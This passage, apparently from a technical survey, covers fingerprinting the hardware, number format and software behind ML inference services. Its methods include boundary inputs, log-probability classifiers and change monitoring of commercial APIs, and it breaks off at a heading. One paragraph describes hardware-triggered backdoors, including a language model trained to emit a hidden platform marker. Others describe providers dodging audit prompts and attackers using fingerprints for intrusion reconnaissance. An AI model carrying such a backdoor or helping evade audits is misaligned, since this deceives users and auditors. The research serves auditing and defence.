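Even so, the H100 remained distinguishable because ReproFuse leaves the attention step to the standard software, which used a different routine on that GPU. Its margins matched those of the other GPUs at only about 10% of tokens. The typical difference was around 0.000008 nats, so a service that rounds its log probabilities to four decimal places would hide most of these differences.

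Most other work on reproducibility aims for less. Thinking Machines developed batch-invariant kernels, which give a request the same output whatever the batch size, but don't make different GPU types agree. *BlockLock* (2026) likewise promises identical bits only within one deployment, and counts each GPU architecture as a separate deployment. Such systems make inference deterministic but not consistent across GPU types, so they remove much of the variation that hinders an observer while preserving the differences between GPU types.

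## Inputs whose predicted label depends on the machine

An image classifier that returns only a label hides nearly all the differences described so far. A deviation of one part in a million changes the label only if the model's probabilities for the top two classes are within about a millionth of each other. If every gap between 0 and 1 were equally common, only about one image in a million would be that close.

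*Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) compares the outputs of the same speech classifier on a CPU and a GPU. For a typical input, the largest difference in any score was about 0.0000014. The two processors agreed on the label for 25,794 of 25,820 inputs, or 99.9%. These were altered inputs that had already changed the model's prediction once, so the processors would probably agree even more often on ordinary recordings.

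Inputs whose predicted label depends on the platform are rare, but an observer who sees only labels can construct one deliberately. Such an input, called a boundary sample, lies very close to the boundary between two classes. Rounding puts this boundary in a slightly different place on each platform, and the sample lies between two of these places.

### Searching for the boundary

The nine-machine study from 2021, *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines*, introduced boundary samples and a method for finding them. The search starts from an ordinary test image and uses the gradient, which shows for each pixel how a small change would affect the model's output. It keeps only the gradient's sign, so each step changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down:

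new image = old image + l · α · δ · sign(gradient)

Here α is a fixed step size and δ is the gap between the highest and second-highest confidence. The factor l is 1 while the model labels the image correctly and −1 once it gets the label wrong.

At first the model is confident, so δ is large and the image changes in large steps. As the second class's score approaches the first's, δ and the steps shrink. If a step crosses the boundary, l changes sign and the next step goes back. With a fixed step size, the image would keep jumping across the boundary without getting closer to it.

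The search stops when the gap falls below 0.00000001 or after 300 steps. Between 0.25 and 0.5, neighbouring binary32 numbers are about 0.00000003 apart, so in that range the first condition requires an exact tie.

The researchers published one example for each of their three data sets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). Each example is an image that an Intel and an AMD processor labelled differently.

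| Data set | Processor | Label | Highest confidence | Second-highest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Intel | 9 | 0.49980018 | 0.49979922 |
| MNIST | AMD | 4 | 0.49979982 | 0.49979958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Intel | coat | 0.31779698 | 0.31779516 |
| Fashion-MNIST | AMD | T-shirt | 0.31779578 | 0.31779578 |
| CIFAR-10 | Intel | cat | 0.29437256 | 0.2943725 |
| CIFAR-10 | AMD | dog | 0.2943726 | 0.2943721 |

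In the MNIST example, assuming that 4 and 9 are the two leading classes on both machines, the confidence in "9" is 0.0000006 lower on the AMD processor and the confidence in "4" is 0.0000006 higher. This reverses the order of the two classes, though so small a difference would not change the label of an ordinary image. The Fashion-MNIST image produced an exact tie on the AMD processor, so its label on that machine depended on how the software breaks ties.

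The researchers then generated 100 samples per data set. The label differed between machines for 48% of the samples on MNIST, 12% on Fashion-MNIST and 3% on CIFAR-10. These rates are low partly because the formula uses only one machine's gradients and confidences. It moves the image close to that machine's boundary, but the image lies between that boundary and another machine's only by chance.

### How boundary samples differ from adversarial examples

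The search adapts a standard method for making adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model mislabels them. Attackers try to push these inputs well past the model's decision boundary because they want them to be mislabeled on every machine, and even by other models. A boundary sample must instead get different labels on different machines, no matter which label is correct, so it has to stay within the narrow gap between the machines' decision boundaries.

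### Telling processors apart by a single label

In *iNNformant*, Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021) extended the search to all the machines they wanted to tell apart. They intended it for licensing, where a model's owner could check whether a customer runs the model on the approved hardware. The test images should look ordinary, because a customer who recognized them could send them to an approved machine and everything else to a cheaper one.

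The search starts on a local computer, where queries are fast and free, and moves the image until the model's two highest confidences are within about a millionth of each other. If the steps become too small to change the prediction, the search enlarges them until the prediction changes again. It then queries rented machines with the other processor types. If all the types give the same label, the search moves the image towards the nearest of their decision boundaries. If they disagree but no type is alone in its label, the search moves the image until only one type in the smaller group still gives that group's label.

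One published image originally showed a shirt, which the local processor recognised with 95.59% confidence. After the search, AMD Rome still labelled it a shirt with 50.00011% confidence, Intel Haswell and Broadwell with 50.00008%, and Skylake and Cascade Lake with 50.00004%. The older Sandy Bridge and Ivy Bridge processors labelled it a coat, with 49.99996%. If a service using one of these processors returns "coat", it must be running on Sandy Bridge or Ivy Bridge.

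The search succeeded if it found an image that one of the four processor types labeled differently from the other three. It did so for 70.5% of 400 images from Fashion-MNIST and 28.25% of 400 from CIFAR-10. The search cannot choose which type will differ, but about 40 attempts on Fashion-MNIST or 85 on CIFAR-10 give a 99% chance of finding an image that singles out a particular type, even the one that differs least often.

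The method requires the model itself and access to every candidate processor. It treats each processor generation as one platform, although the later study of 75 platforms found that the number of cores also changes the output. The researchers found no boundary samples in reasonable time for ImageNet, which contains much larger photographs.

The image format is a more practical problem. Ordinary image files store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and rounding a sample's pixels usually stops its label from depending on the machine. The researchers measured visibility with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher for smaller changes, and assembled sets in which every image scored at least 70 decibels. At 70 decibels, the typical change is about 0.08 of one brightness step, so saving the picture as an 8-bit file would erase it. Schlögl and colleagues left this problem open.

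### Border inputs for number formats and GPUs

Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, applied the idea to GPUs under the name "border inputs". They wanted to give customers a way to check whether a provider really uses the hardware it charges for. Their search involves two platforms, A and B, from the start and tries to increase the loss

L = CE(F_A(x), y_B) + CE(F_B(x), y_A)

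F_A(x) is the model's output for image x on platform A, and y_A is the label it predicts there. CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a label. While both platforms predict the same label, increasing L pushes the image away from that label and towards the decision boundary. Once the predictions differ, increasing L widens the disagreement by lowering the probability that each platform gives to the other's label. The search also rounds the pixels to whole numbers, so the images can be saved as PNG files without changing their pixel values.

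On a single GPU, the method always found images whose predicted label differed between two number formats, for example one labelled a frog in FP16 and a plane in 8-bit integers. This case is easy because changing the format changes the numbers far more than changing the order of addition does. Between an RTX 8000 and an A100, the method succeeded in five of seven formats and failed in the two 8-bit floating-point ones.

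The search failed in all seven cases between the RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti. The two cards belong to the same hardware generation and have a similar number of matrix units. The researchers conclude that the cards fall into the same equivalence class, in which case a better search would not help. They also could not distinguish different CUDA versions on one RTX 8000 for the ResNet18 classifier they tested.

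An observer needs only the predicted labels to use these images, but needs the model to create them. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested whether images made for one model also work on others. The task was to recognise which of seven number formats an unseen model used. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of a format's cases that the method finds with the share of its identifications that are right. Guessing would score 0.144. Images made with MobileNet-v2 scored 0.345 on average, those made with ResNet18 scored 0.206, and those made with VGG16 scored 0.147, about the same as guessing. All the tests used one type of GPU. Telling GPUs apart through an unknown model would probably be even harder, because outputs differ less between GPUs than between formats.

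Whether a border image works also depends on batch size. Some worked at several sizes, but none worked at every size, so an observer would need a separate set for each common one. The same study identifies platforms from the probabilities a model returns, a method that works much better for language models.

### Different software on the same processor

Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, showed that software alone can change the predicted label. They compared six libraries that carry out matrix operations for frameworks such as PyTorch. Four ran on the same Intel processor. The other two, Apple's Accelerate and Nvidia's cuBLAS, require their makers' hardware, so comparisons with them combine the effects of hardware and software.

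The search gives each library a different target label and moves the image along the average of the libraries' gradients. These gradients pull the image in opposite directions, which keeps it near the boundary between the labels. The search rounds the image to whole pixel values before calculating each gradient, so it always works with an image that could exist as a file. For pairs of CPU libraries on CIFAR-10, rounding before each gradient produced about 2.2 times as many successes as rounding only when checking the result.

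Such coarse pixel steps can hit such a small target probably because a CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 values. Each value affects the confidences differently, so combinations of whole steps allow very fine adjustments.

Möller and colleagues found inputs with conflicting labels for every pair of libraries. The table compares their method's average success rates with those of two earlier methods under the same conditions.

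| Search method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10, two CPU libraries | CIFAR-10, CPU library and GPU library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with competing libraries | 19.19% | 13.61% | 95.26% |
| 2021 boundary search | 0% | 1.41% | 67.38% |
| Standard adversarial search | 0% | 0% | 1.76% |

The last row confirms that adversarial examples are poor substitutes for boundary samples, even though this search looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label and so should stop near the boundary.

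The GPU results are so much higher because the GPU has its own convolution code. PyTorch appears to use the same convolution code with all the CPU libraries, so their outputs differ only because of the later layers. On ImageNet, where the 2021 search had found nothing, the new search succeeded for 27 to 44% of images between CPU libraries and for all 128 test images between a CPU library and the GPU.

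The Fashion-MNIST network has no convolutional layers. In the nine-machine study, a network without convolutions gave identical outputs on every machine, but all the machines ran the same version of TensorFlow. Changing the library can evidently create differences where changing the processor did not.

Möller and colleagues also added random changes of a fixed size to successful images and checked whether the two libraries still disagreed. The regions of disagreement extended from 1 to 100,000 spacings, though they rarely exceeded 100 between CPU libraries. For pixel values between 0.5 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, 100 spacings is about 0.000006, far less than one brightness step (about 0.004). 100,000 spacings is about one and a half steps. A service that resizes or recompresses uploaded images would therefore move most of these samples out of their region, unless the observer knew the exact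 procedure and included it in the search.

The researchers propose a defence that uses the small size of these regions. The service adds a little noise to each input, computed from the input itself and a secret key. The same image always gets the same noise, so the model remains deterministic, but an outsider can't predict where the noise will move the image. Against an attacker who knew everything except the key, the attack's success rate fell to 0 on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it fell to 0 between CPU and GPU libraries and to 0.69% between CPU libraries. Accuracy did not drop. Adversarial training, the usual defence against adversarial examples, did not work well enough because it moves the decision boundary without removing the differences between platforms.

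### Why language models need a different search

Gradient searches work badly on language models because a prompt consists of whole tokens, which can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. After each gradient step, Zhang and colleagues had to replace the result with valid tokens, which often undid the progress. With enough attempts they found prompts that gave different answers in different number formats, but the process was unstable. It also needed too much memory for larger models, since calculating a gradient requires storing all the network's intermediate values. They concluded that border inputs do not suit language models.

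Crafted inputs are also less necessary with language models, because long answers usually contain near-ties. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that between 64% and 70% of ordinary programming prompts produced different text in BF16 than in FP16.

A year after Zhang and colleagues' negative result, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) showed how to find border inputs for language models without gradients. The method is to send a service many random prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature the service allows, and keep the prompts for which the first token of the answer varies. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial services tested. The study covered 131 services offering 78 models.

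Such prompts are sensitive because a low temperature magnifies small differences between logits. If the logits of the two leading tokens differ by g, the odds between them at temperature τ are e^(g/τ) to 1. With an exact tie, each token has a probability of 50%. At a temperature of 0.001, changing one logit by only 0.01 raises the odds to about 22,000 to 1, so one of the tokens almost disappears from the answers. If the gap had already been 1, the same change would have had no visible effect. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that as the temperature approaches zero, small changes to the model become easier to detect with tied prompts and harder to detect with all others.

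The method is meant to detect when a provider changes something, at about a thirtieth of the cost of comparable text-only methods. A changed answer could come from a new version of the model, coarser quantization or a different GPU, and identifying which requires reference answers from known platforms. The search also depends on the service's own variability. At temperature zero, a fully deterministic service with batch-invariant software would return the same token all three times, so the search would find no inputs to select.

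### Models altered to depend on the platform

Someone who can alter a model before its users install it can make its behaviour depend on the platform, without having to search for a special input. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that the result of a safety check on such a network may not hold on the machine that later runs it. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, made image classifiers label a chosen image differently on two Nvidia GPUs. They succeeded in more than 94% of attempts for every pair of GPUs whose outputs differed at all, even in binary32. As a defence, adding noise to the input helped only above about 1,000 spacings, and changing the batch size was unreliable. Switching to mixed precision left 10 to 25% of the backdoors working, while a single step of further training left at most 6%. Loose,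 Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *FloatDoor*, extended the idea to a language model, which began its answers with an invisible marker for the platform. The marker was correct in 92 to 99% of answers, and scores on two standard benchmarks changed by less than one percentage point. Running the model in binary32 or removing a tenth of its weights made the marker fail on more than 99% of prompts, but Loose and colleagues warn that an attacker who anticipated these defences might get around them.

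## Identifying hardware and software from returned probabilities

A customer of a language-model service pays for a named model, often in a stated number format and sometimes on a stated GPU, but receives only the answers. The provider could save money with a smaller model, a coarser format or an older card. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, write the customer's question as a hypothesis test. Let P_spec(y|x) be the probability that the advertised model gives answer y to prompt x, and P_actual(y|x) the probability that the service gives it. The provider is honest if

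P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for every prompt x

A check that flagged every deviation from the customer's own probabilities would flag almost every provider, including honest ones, because different GPUs produce slightly different probabilities. A usable check therefore has to specify which deviations count. A customer who cares only about the model and its format needs to ignore deviations caused by hardware, while one who paid for an H100 needs to isolate them. Money is not the only reason to check the hardware. Zhang and colleagues point out that a provider with the wrong GPUs may also lack promised security features or run the GPUs in a country that the contract excludes.

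A model's output text alone reveals little about its number format. Cai and colleagues trained four kinds of text classifier to distinguish the answers of four language models from those of their FP8 and INT8 versions. With 10,000 training samples per version, every classifier scored between 48% and 52%, where guessing gives 50%. Log probabilities reveal much more when the service returns them.

### How the classifier reads a number

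Zhang and colleagues' method for language models starts with a request for 16 random words. The researchers write the beginning of the answer, including the first few random words, and the model supplies the rest. Many candidates for the next token have similar probabilities because no particular word has to come next. With an ordinary question, one token would often have nearly all the probability, and the scores of the others would be far lower or even minus infinity, which gives the classifier no information.

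At each position, the researchers collect the scores of the 256 highest-scoring tokens. They split each binary32 score into its sign, exponent and fraction and treat each part as a whole number. For example, a token with a probability of 50% has a log probability of −0.6931472, which has a sign bit of 1, a stored exponent of 126 and a fraction of 3,240,472. If the score deviates to the next binary32 value in either direction, the fraction becomes 3,240,473 or 3,240,471, while the sign and exponent stay the same.

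Some formats are easy to recognize from the fraction bits. A BF16 number stores only 7 fraction bits, so after conversion to binary32 the last 16 of the 23 bits are zero and the fraction, read as an integer, is a multiple of 65,536. For FP16 it is a multiple of 8,192. These zeros are visible in raw logits but usually not in log probabilities, which the software computes by subtracting a common amount from all the logits. If it does this in binary32, the result fills the empty bits.

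The method uses a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates labelled groups by the widest possible gap. Each example combines the three parts of every score from four responses. The researchers collected 256 responses per platform, about 60,000 tokens. That costs less than $3 at the prices they cite, so the main expense is access to the platforms. Unlike the search for border inputs, the method requires no gradients and no communication between the machines, which makes it practical for large models.

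### Results for a known model

The method works best if the customer can run the same model on every candidate platform. Zhang and colleagues first varied one factor at a time with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The classifier separated an A100 from an A6000, FP16 from BF16, and plain attention code from the faster FlashAttention-2, all without error. They then combined these differences. The table gives the share of samples that the classifier assigned to exactly the right combination.

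| Candidates | Chance | All formats | BF16 only | FP16 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18: three Nvidia GPUs, two formats, three kinds of attention code | 5.6% | 83.9% | 100% | 67.8% |
| 16: two Nvidia GPUs, two formats, two kinds of attention code, two divisions of work, served through SGLang | 6.3% | 99.1% | 100% | 98.2% |
| 8: four GPU types from Nvidia and AMD, two formats, with a 70-billion-parameter model | 12.5% | 97.3% | 100% | 94.6% |
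| 6: chips from Amazon, AMD and Nvidia, two formats | 16.7% | 96.4% | 98.9% | 93.9% |

In the first test, the classifier recognised all nine BF16 combinations perfectly but each FP16 combination only 64% to 74% of the time. Every BF16 combination had a perfect F1 score, so the classifier never mistook an FP16 sample for a BF16 one and always got the format right. All its errors were confusions among the nine FP16 combinations, where random guessing would succeed 11% of the time. A customer could therefore be confident about the format but much less confident about the GPU and attention code behind an FP16 service.

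This is probably because FP16 rounds eight times more finely than BF16, and smaller deviations are harder to distinguish from the variation between prompts. Developers release many current models in BF16, which makes it harder for providers to keep their hardware private than FP16 would.

FP16 doesn't reliably hide the hardware, though. The classifier identified 98.2% of FP16 samples in the second test, which ran SGLang, a widely used inference engine, on rented cloud servers. That test was closer to real deployment because the researchers sent queries through the same kind of interface that commercial services offer. It also had fewer GPUs and fewer kinds of attention code to tell apart. Instead, it included two ways of dividing the model among the GPUs, which change the order of the sums and may be easier to recognise.

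The third test has a similar complication because the model ran on different numbers of cards: two AMD cards, four H100s, eight L40s or eight A40s. The classifier may therefore have partly recognised how the work was divided rather than the chip. However, the L40 and A40 servers divided the work in the same way, and the classifier could still tell them apart in most FP16 samples and all BF16 samples.

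A customer may not care which attention code the provider uses, so Zhang and colleagues relabelled the SGLang samples by GPU alone and trained a new classifier. It correctly identified 97.9% of L40 samples and 99.0% of A40 samples. Grouping samples by GPU also reduces the number of comparisons, since distinguishing 16 combinations pairwise would take 120 classifiers.

Even at these rates, most accusations could be false if few providers cheat. Suppose 1,000 services advertise L40s and 10 of them secretly run the older A40. One test of each service would catch about 10 cheats and wrongly accuse about 21 honest providers. Repeating the test would solve this if the errors were independent, but if an honest provider's software happened to make an L40 resemble the A40s in the training data, the classifier would repeat the same mistake.

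### Results for an unknown model

If the provider keeps its model secret, the customer has to train the classifier on other models and hope that the patterns carry over. Zhang and colleagues tested this with eight open language models and four formats: FP16, BF16, an 8-bit integer format and a 4-bit format. Here they supplied eight of the 16 random words themselves instead of three. Accuracy on models outside the training set ranged from 22.7% to 60.3%, compared with 25% by chance.

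The composition of the training set probably explains much of this range. The worst result was for Phi-3.5-mini, the only model of its family among the eight. The classifier correctly identified 86.5% of its 8-bit samples, 4.1% of its 4-bit samples and none at other precisions, so it seems to have labelled almost everything as 8-bit. The better results, 53.8% and above, were all for Qwen models, and each time the training set contained at least one other Qwen model. A customer who knows a secret model's family well enough to train on related models already has substantial information about it.

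The paper's abstract reports a gain of up to three times over chance, but its results section reports three to five times. The best result for language models is only 2.4 times chance. The higher range fits the image classifiers, which the researchers tested using the same seven formats as for border inputs. The average F1 score for these classifiers on unseen networks was 0.486 to 0.677, depending on the training network, or 3.4 to 4.7 times the 0.144 expected from guessing.

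Identification may have been easier in the image tests because they used logits. The classifier recognised BF16 and FP16 almost perfectly on unseen networks, except when it had trained on MobileNet-v2, where the F1 score was still 0.8. Reliance on the trailing zeros, which are the same in every model, would explain this. The classifier did far worse on binary32, which has no such zeros. The language-model tests apparently used log probabilities, at least in part, which would have removed the zeros.

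The tests on unknown models covered only the number format, so they provide no evidence that anyone could identify the GPU behind a secret model in this way.

### Checking a provider's claims

The classifier always returns one of the platforms on its list. If the provider uses a chip, an attention routine or a software version that the customer never tested, the classifier will return the most similar platform on the list. Zhang and colleagues consider a complete list realistic because, as far as they know, customers can rent all the hardware now used to serve models. But the list also has to cover the software, which changes far more often than the hardware. An honest provider that updates its attention code could look like one that has swapped its GPUs.

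This method cannot distinguish platforms in the same equivalence class. Like the search for border inputs, it could not separate the RTX 8000 from the RTX 2080 Ti. This matters to a customer only if the cheaper card in such a pair is also worse in some respect the outputs don't show, such as security.

Batch size is a bigger obstacle. As with border inputs, the customer needs a separate reference for each common size, and because continuous batching can change the size mid-response, a single response may not match any one reference throughout. A large service may also send successive requests to different GPUs, which would give the customer a mixture of fingerprints. The variation that disturbs the customer's measurement may also be useful to a competitor. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), a study of how token probabilities vary between runs, notes that an attacker might use such variation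 to infer a provider's hardware, batch size or load.

A provider could also disturb the fingerprint deliberately. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues suggest flipping random bits in the logits or adding noise to the inputs. They expect the bit flips to have little downside but warn that noisy inputs could make the model less useful. They don't report testing either measure, so the paper doesn't show how much noise the classifier could tolerate.

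Most services don't return the necessary data. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a request to every endpoint on OpenRouter (an endpoint is one model offered by one provider). Of the 710 that responded, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities, and only for the top 5 to 20 tokens, less than a tenth of the 256 values per token in Zhang and colleagues' setup. In a March 2025 comparison by Cai and colleagues, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned 20 values, Together and Cohere returned only the chosen token's value, and Anthropic and Mistral returned none.

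Cai and colleagues also consider a provider who cheats actively. The provider could recognise likely test prompts, answer only those with the advertised model, and return genuine log probabilities. A request for 16 random words, repeated hundreds of times, would be easy to recognise. Alternatively, the provider could use the cheaper model for only a fraction of requests. This works well against tests that compare the distribution of texts. When an 8-bit version gave 20% of the answers and the genuine model gave the rest, such a test detected the substitution hardly more often than it raised a false alarm.

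Customers who don't care which GPU is used can treat the deviations it causes as noise. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing language-model services, measures how far each run is from an ideal run of the same model in full precision. Ordinary rounding errors should produce a stable and predictable spread of distances, while a different model or aggressive quantization produces much larger distances. *DiFR* (2025) compares the generated tokens with those of a trusted reference that uses the same random seed, the number that determines all the random choices during sampling. Fixing the seed leaves an honest provider very little freedom in its output. The method detected 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens with an AUC above 0.999. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered case looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.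 The method requires the provider to cooperate on the seed.

Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that can certify which software and model they are running. In their test on an H100, the protection reduced tokens per second by 15% with one request at a time and by 3% with 64 at a time. The customer has to trust the chip maker instead of the provider, and the method works only if the provider offers it.

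### Monitoring deployed services

The evidence from commercial services concerns the simpler question of whether anything has changed since the customer last checked. The customer compares the service's new answers with its past ones, and so needs neither the model nor a list of platforms.

In their log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues send a service the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output. They record the log probabilities of the leading candidates for that token and repeat the request every hour. Individual values fluctuate, as they found with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks, but they fluctuate around an average. To compare two periods, the researchers compute each token's average log probability in both and then take the mean absolute difference:

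S = (1/n) · Σ |a_i − b_i|

Here n is the number of different tokens observed, and a_i and b_i are the averages for token i in the first and second period. A token missing from one response's list gets the lowest value on that list. To judge whether S is larger than chance would produce, a permutation test shuffles the responses between the two periods many times and counts how often the shuffled data give an S at least as large as the observed one.

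The tests covered five open models, with 58 altered versions of each made by further training, removing weights, or adding random noise to them. To imitate a busy server, the test prompts were batched with other requests. The table compares the method with two that use only text. Costs are for a year of hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
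| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing distributions of longer answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The log probabilities revealed even a single step of further training. But the tests altered only the weights, so they don't measure how well the method detects a change of GPU or software.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses. Each hour, they compared the latest 24 responses with the previous 24. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Fireworks had nine changes across 14 endpoints, while OpenAI had none across 19. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable.

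The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The 37 changes in output therefore remain unexplained, and the provider may have had an ordinary reason for each.

The method also cannot distinguish a changed model from changed hardware, as Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that providers should disclose both kinds of change, since either can affect a customer's results. But the threshold hints at the cause. An S of 1.0 means that the log probabilities moved by 1 nat on average, which makes a token about 2.7 times more or less likely. In the measurements by Cooper and colleagues described earlier, changing the GPU type in BF16 typically moved the margin between the top two tokens by only 0.063 nats. The two quantities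 differ, but the effect of a GPU change alone would probably be far too small to trigger an alarm. Most of the 37 changes were therefore probably larger, such as new weights, much coarser quantization, a different hidden instruction to the model or a software fault. For the same reason, the absence of alarms at OpenAI is not evidence that the company kept the same hardware.

The pattern of a change can sometimes narrow down its cause. At one endpoint of the provider Chutes, the tokens' names changed but their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues suspect a superficial change in the tokenizer, the component that converts between text and tokens. A new GPU would have slightly altered the probabilities without changing the names.

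Chauvin and colleagues later used border inputs, a method that requires only text, to check 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, and found lasting changes at eight. One change matched an entry in Together's public changelog, which records that the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter one on January 29, 2026. Two other changes, at different providers, may reflect a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model. Hourly monitoring with this method would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year, so changes can now be detected cheaply without log probabilities.

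Chauvin and colleagues propose that customers use such cheap monitoring to decide when a more thorough investigation is worthwhile. For an open model, that investigation could include a classifier like the one by Zhang and colleagues. Providers can make even the cheap monitoring more expensive, whether or not they intend to. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, though not for requests sent to it directly.

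## Identifying hardware and software from text alone

Most chat services return no log probabilities, so a numerical deviation reaches the user only if it changes a word. At temperature zero, this happens when two candidate tokens are nearly tied. Suppose that the leading token has the logit z₁ on one platform and a rival has z₂, and that on another platform these logits differ by Δ₁ and Δ₂. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* gives the exact condition for the rival to overtake the leader:

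Δ₂ − Δ₁ > z₁ − z₂

If both logits shift by the same amount, the left side is zero and the text stays the same, however large the shift.

### How a rounding error becomes a different word

Near-ties are common partly because BF16 is coarse. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so two logits in this range are either equal or at least 0.125 apart. The diverging runs by Yuan and colleagues described earlier fit this pattern. In one run, "know" was 1.133 times as likely as "have", a ratio of e^0.125, which corresponds to a single BF16 step. In the other run, the two words were almost exactly tied.

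The same grid appears in the results for the World Cup question used by Wimbauer and colleagues. The last column below is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, which equals the difference between the two logits.

| System | Probability of "Yes" | Probability of "No" | Logit of "Yes" minus logit of "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang, FlashAttention, A100 | 0.3775 | 0.6224 | −0.50 |
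| SGLang, FlashInfer, H100 | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0 |
| TensorRT-LLM, FlashInfer, H100 | 0.5622 | 0.4378 | +0.25 |

All three differences are multiples of 0.25, as expected from a model that runs in BF16. The first system answers "No" and the third "Yes". The second has a tie, at least to four digits, so its answer may depend on how the engine breaks ties.

The shift in this example is larger than most. The margin moved by 0.75 between the first and third systems, about twelve times the median shift that Cooper and colleagues measured between GPU types. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, may be unusually sensitive. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, its BF16 and FP16 answers diverged at the first token on every prompt, while models from other families typically diverged after 34 to 50 tokens.

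In the same study, a model with 1.1 billion parameters answered 100 mathematics problems in both formats, and 59 of the answers differed. In 30 of these 59 cases, the two leading tokens had exactly equal BF16 logits at the point where the answers split. Where the answers agreed, the median gap between the two leading logits was about 5.9.

A language model uses its own output as input for the next token. After the first changed word, the two systems are processing different texts, so their answers can continue to diverge even without further rounding differences. Of the 59 pairs, 24 differed in length, one of them by 236 tokens under a 256-token limit.

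After the first difference between two platforms' outputs, later differences are mostly consequences of it and add little independent evidence about which platform produced the text. Many short answers can therefore be more informative than one long answer with the same total number of tokens.

### Four sets of prompts

Wimbauer and colleagues used this effect to identify a server's inference engine, attention backend and GPU. A customer could use the method to check that a provider is running the promised hardware, and an attacker could use it to plan a break-in. The researchers cite a flaw in vLLM's video processing, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, that lets outsiders run their own code on the server.

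The attacker needs no access to the target beyond chat, but must know the model and its system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede the user's message. Other attacks can often recover both. The attacker also needs reference copies of every candidate system, so the method suits services built from open-source parts.

The study covered four engines (vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and LMDeploy), six attention backends and three Nvidia GPUs (H100, A100 and L4). Not every engine supports every backend, so the study tested ten engine-backend pairs on each GPU, for a total of 30 systems. Each system ran three small models in BF16: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, which is a reasoning model.

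An engine first processes the whole prompt (prefill), splitting very long prompts into chunks, and then generates the answer one token at a time (decoding). It stores intermediate values for earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them, and can reuse them when another prompt begins in the same way. These stages run different code and add numbers in different orders, so the researchers wrote a set of prompts for each.

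| Prompt set | Prompts | Task | Target stage | Recorded value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | 1,700 | Repeat an unusual string hidden in a text | Decoding | 1 if the answer contains the string, otherwise 0 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 5,000 | Answer a question with one word | Prefill | 1 if the answer starts with "yes", otherwise 0 |
| Long contexts | 150 | Find a number among unrelated words | Chunked prefill | 1 if the answer contains the number, otherwise 0 |
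| Repetition | 100 | Repeat a word or sentence 100 times | Cache reuse | Share of the 100 repetitions completed |

A rare string makes a good target because its tokens compete with other improbable tokens, and a small numerical deviation can cause a copying error. The yes-or-no questions isolate prefill because the answer takes only one decoding step, except with Qwen3-4B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

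The recorded values for each system form one list. If a model repeats a sentence 73 times out of 100, for example, that entry is 0.73. The researchers then trained separate random forests to identify the engine, the backend and the GPU. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on the result. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the answer to a certain question was "yes".

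### Perfect identification at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the method identified all three components without error for all three models. Each system gives the same answers every time, so the classifier only has to find the matching list among the 30 it has already seen. Wimbauer and colleagues describe this as a retrieval task. The result shows that systems with different components produce different lists, but not that the classifier has learned what A100s have in common.

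The researchers then removed prompts until only the necessary ones remained. As few as 113 of the original 6,950 were enough to identify every component, although some cases required several hundred. About 10 prompts reliably identified the engine, while the backend and GPU took close to 100.

The useful prompts differed by model. For Llama-3.2-3B, almost all were yes-or-no questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, many were rare-token and repetition prompts, while Qwen3-4B had the most long-context prompts. An attacker therefore has to select prompts again for each model.

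In principle, five yes-or-no questions could separate 30 systems, since five answers can form 32 combinations. The researchers needed 113 prompts, which suggests that most prompts separate only a few systems from the rest. They chose the prompts using these same 30 systems, so a new system could give the same answers as an existing one to all 113. The attacker would then have to search for more prompts.

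### Identification when the service samples at random

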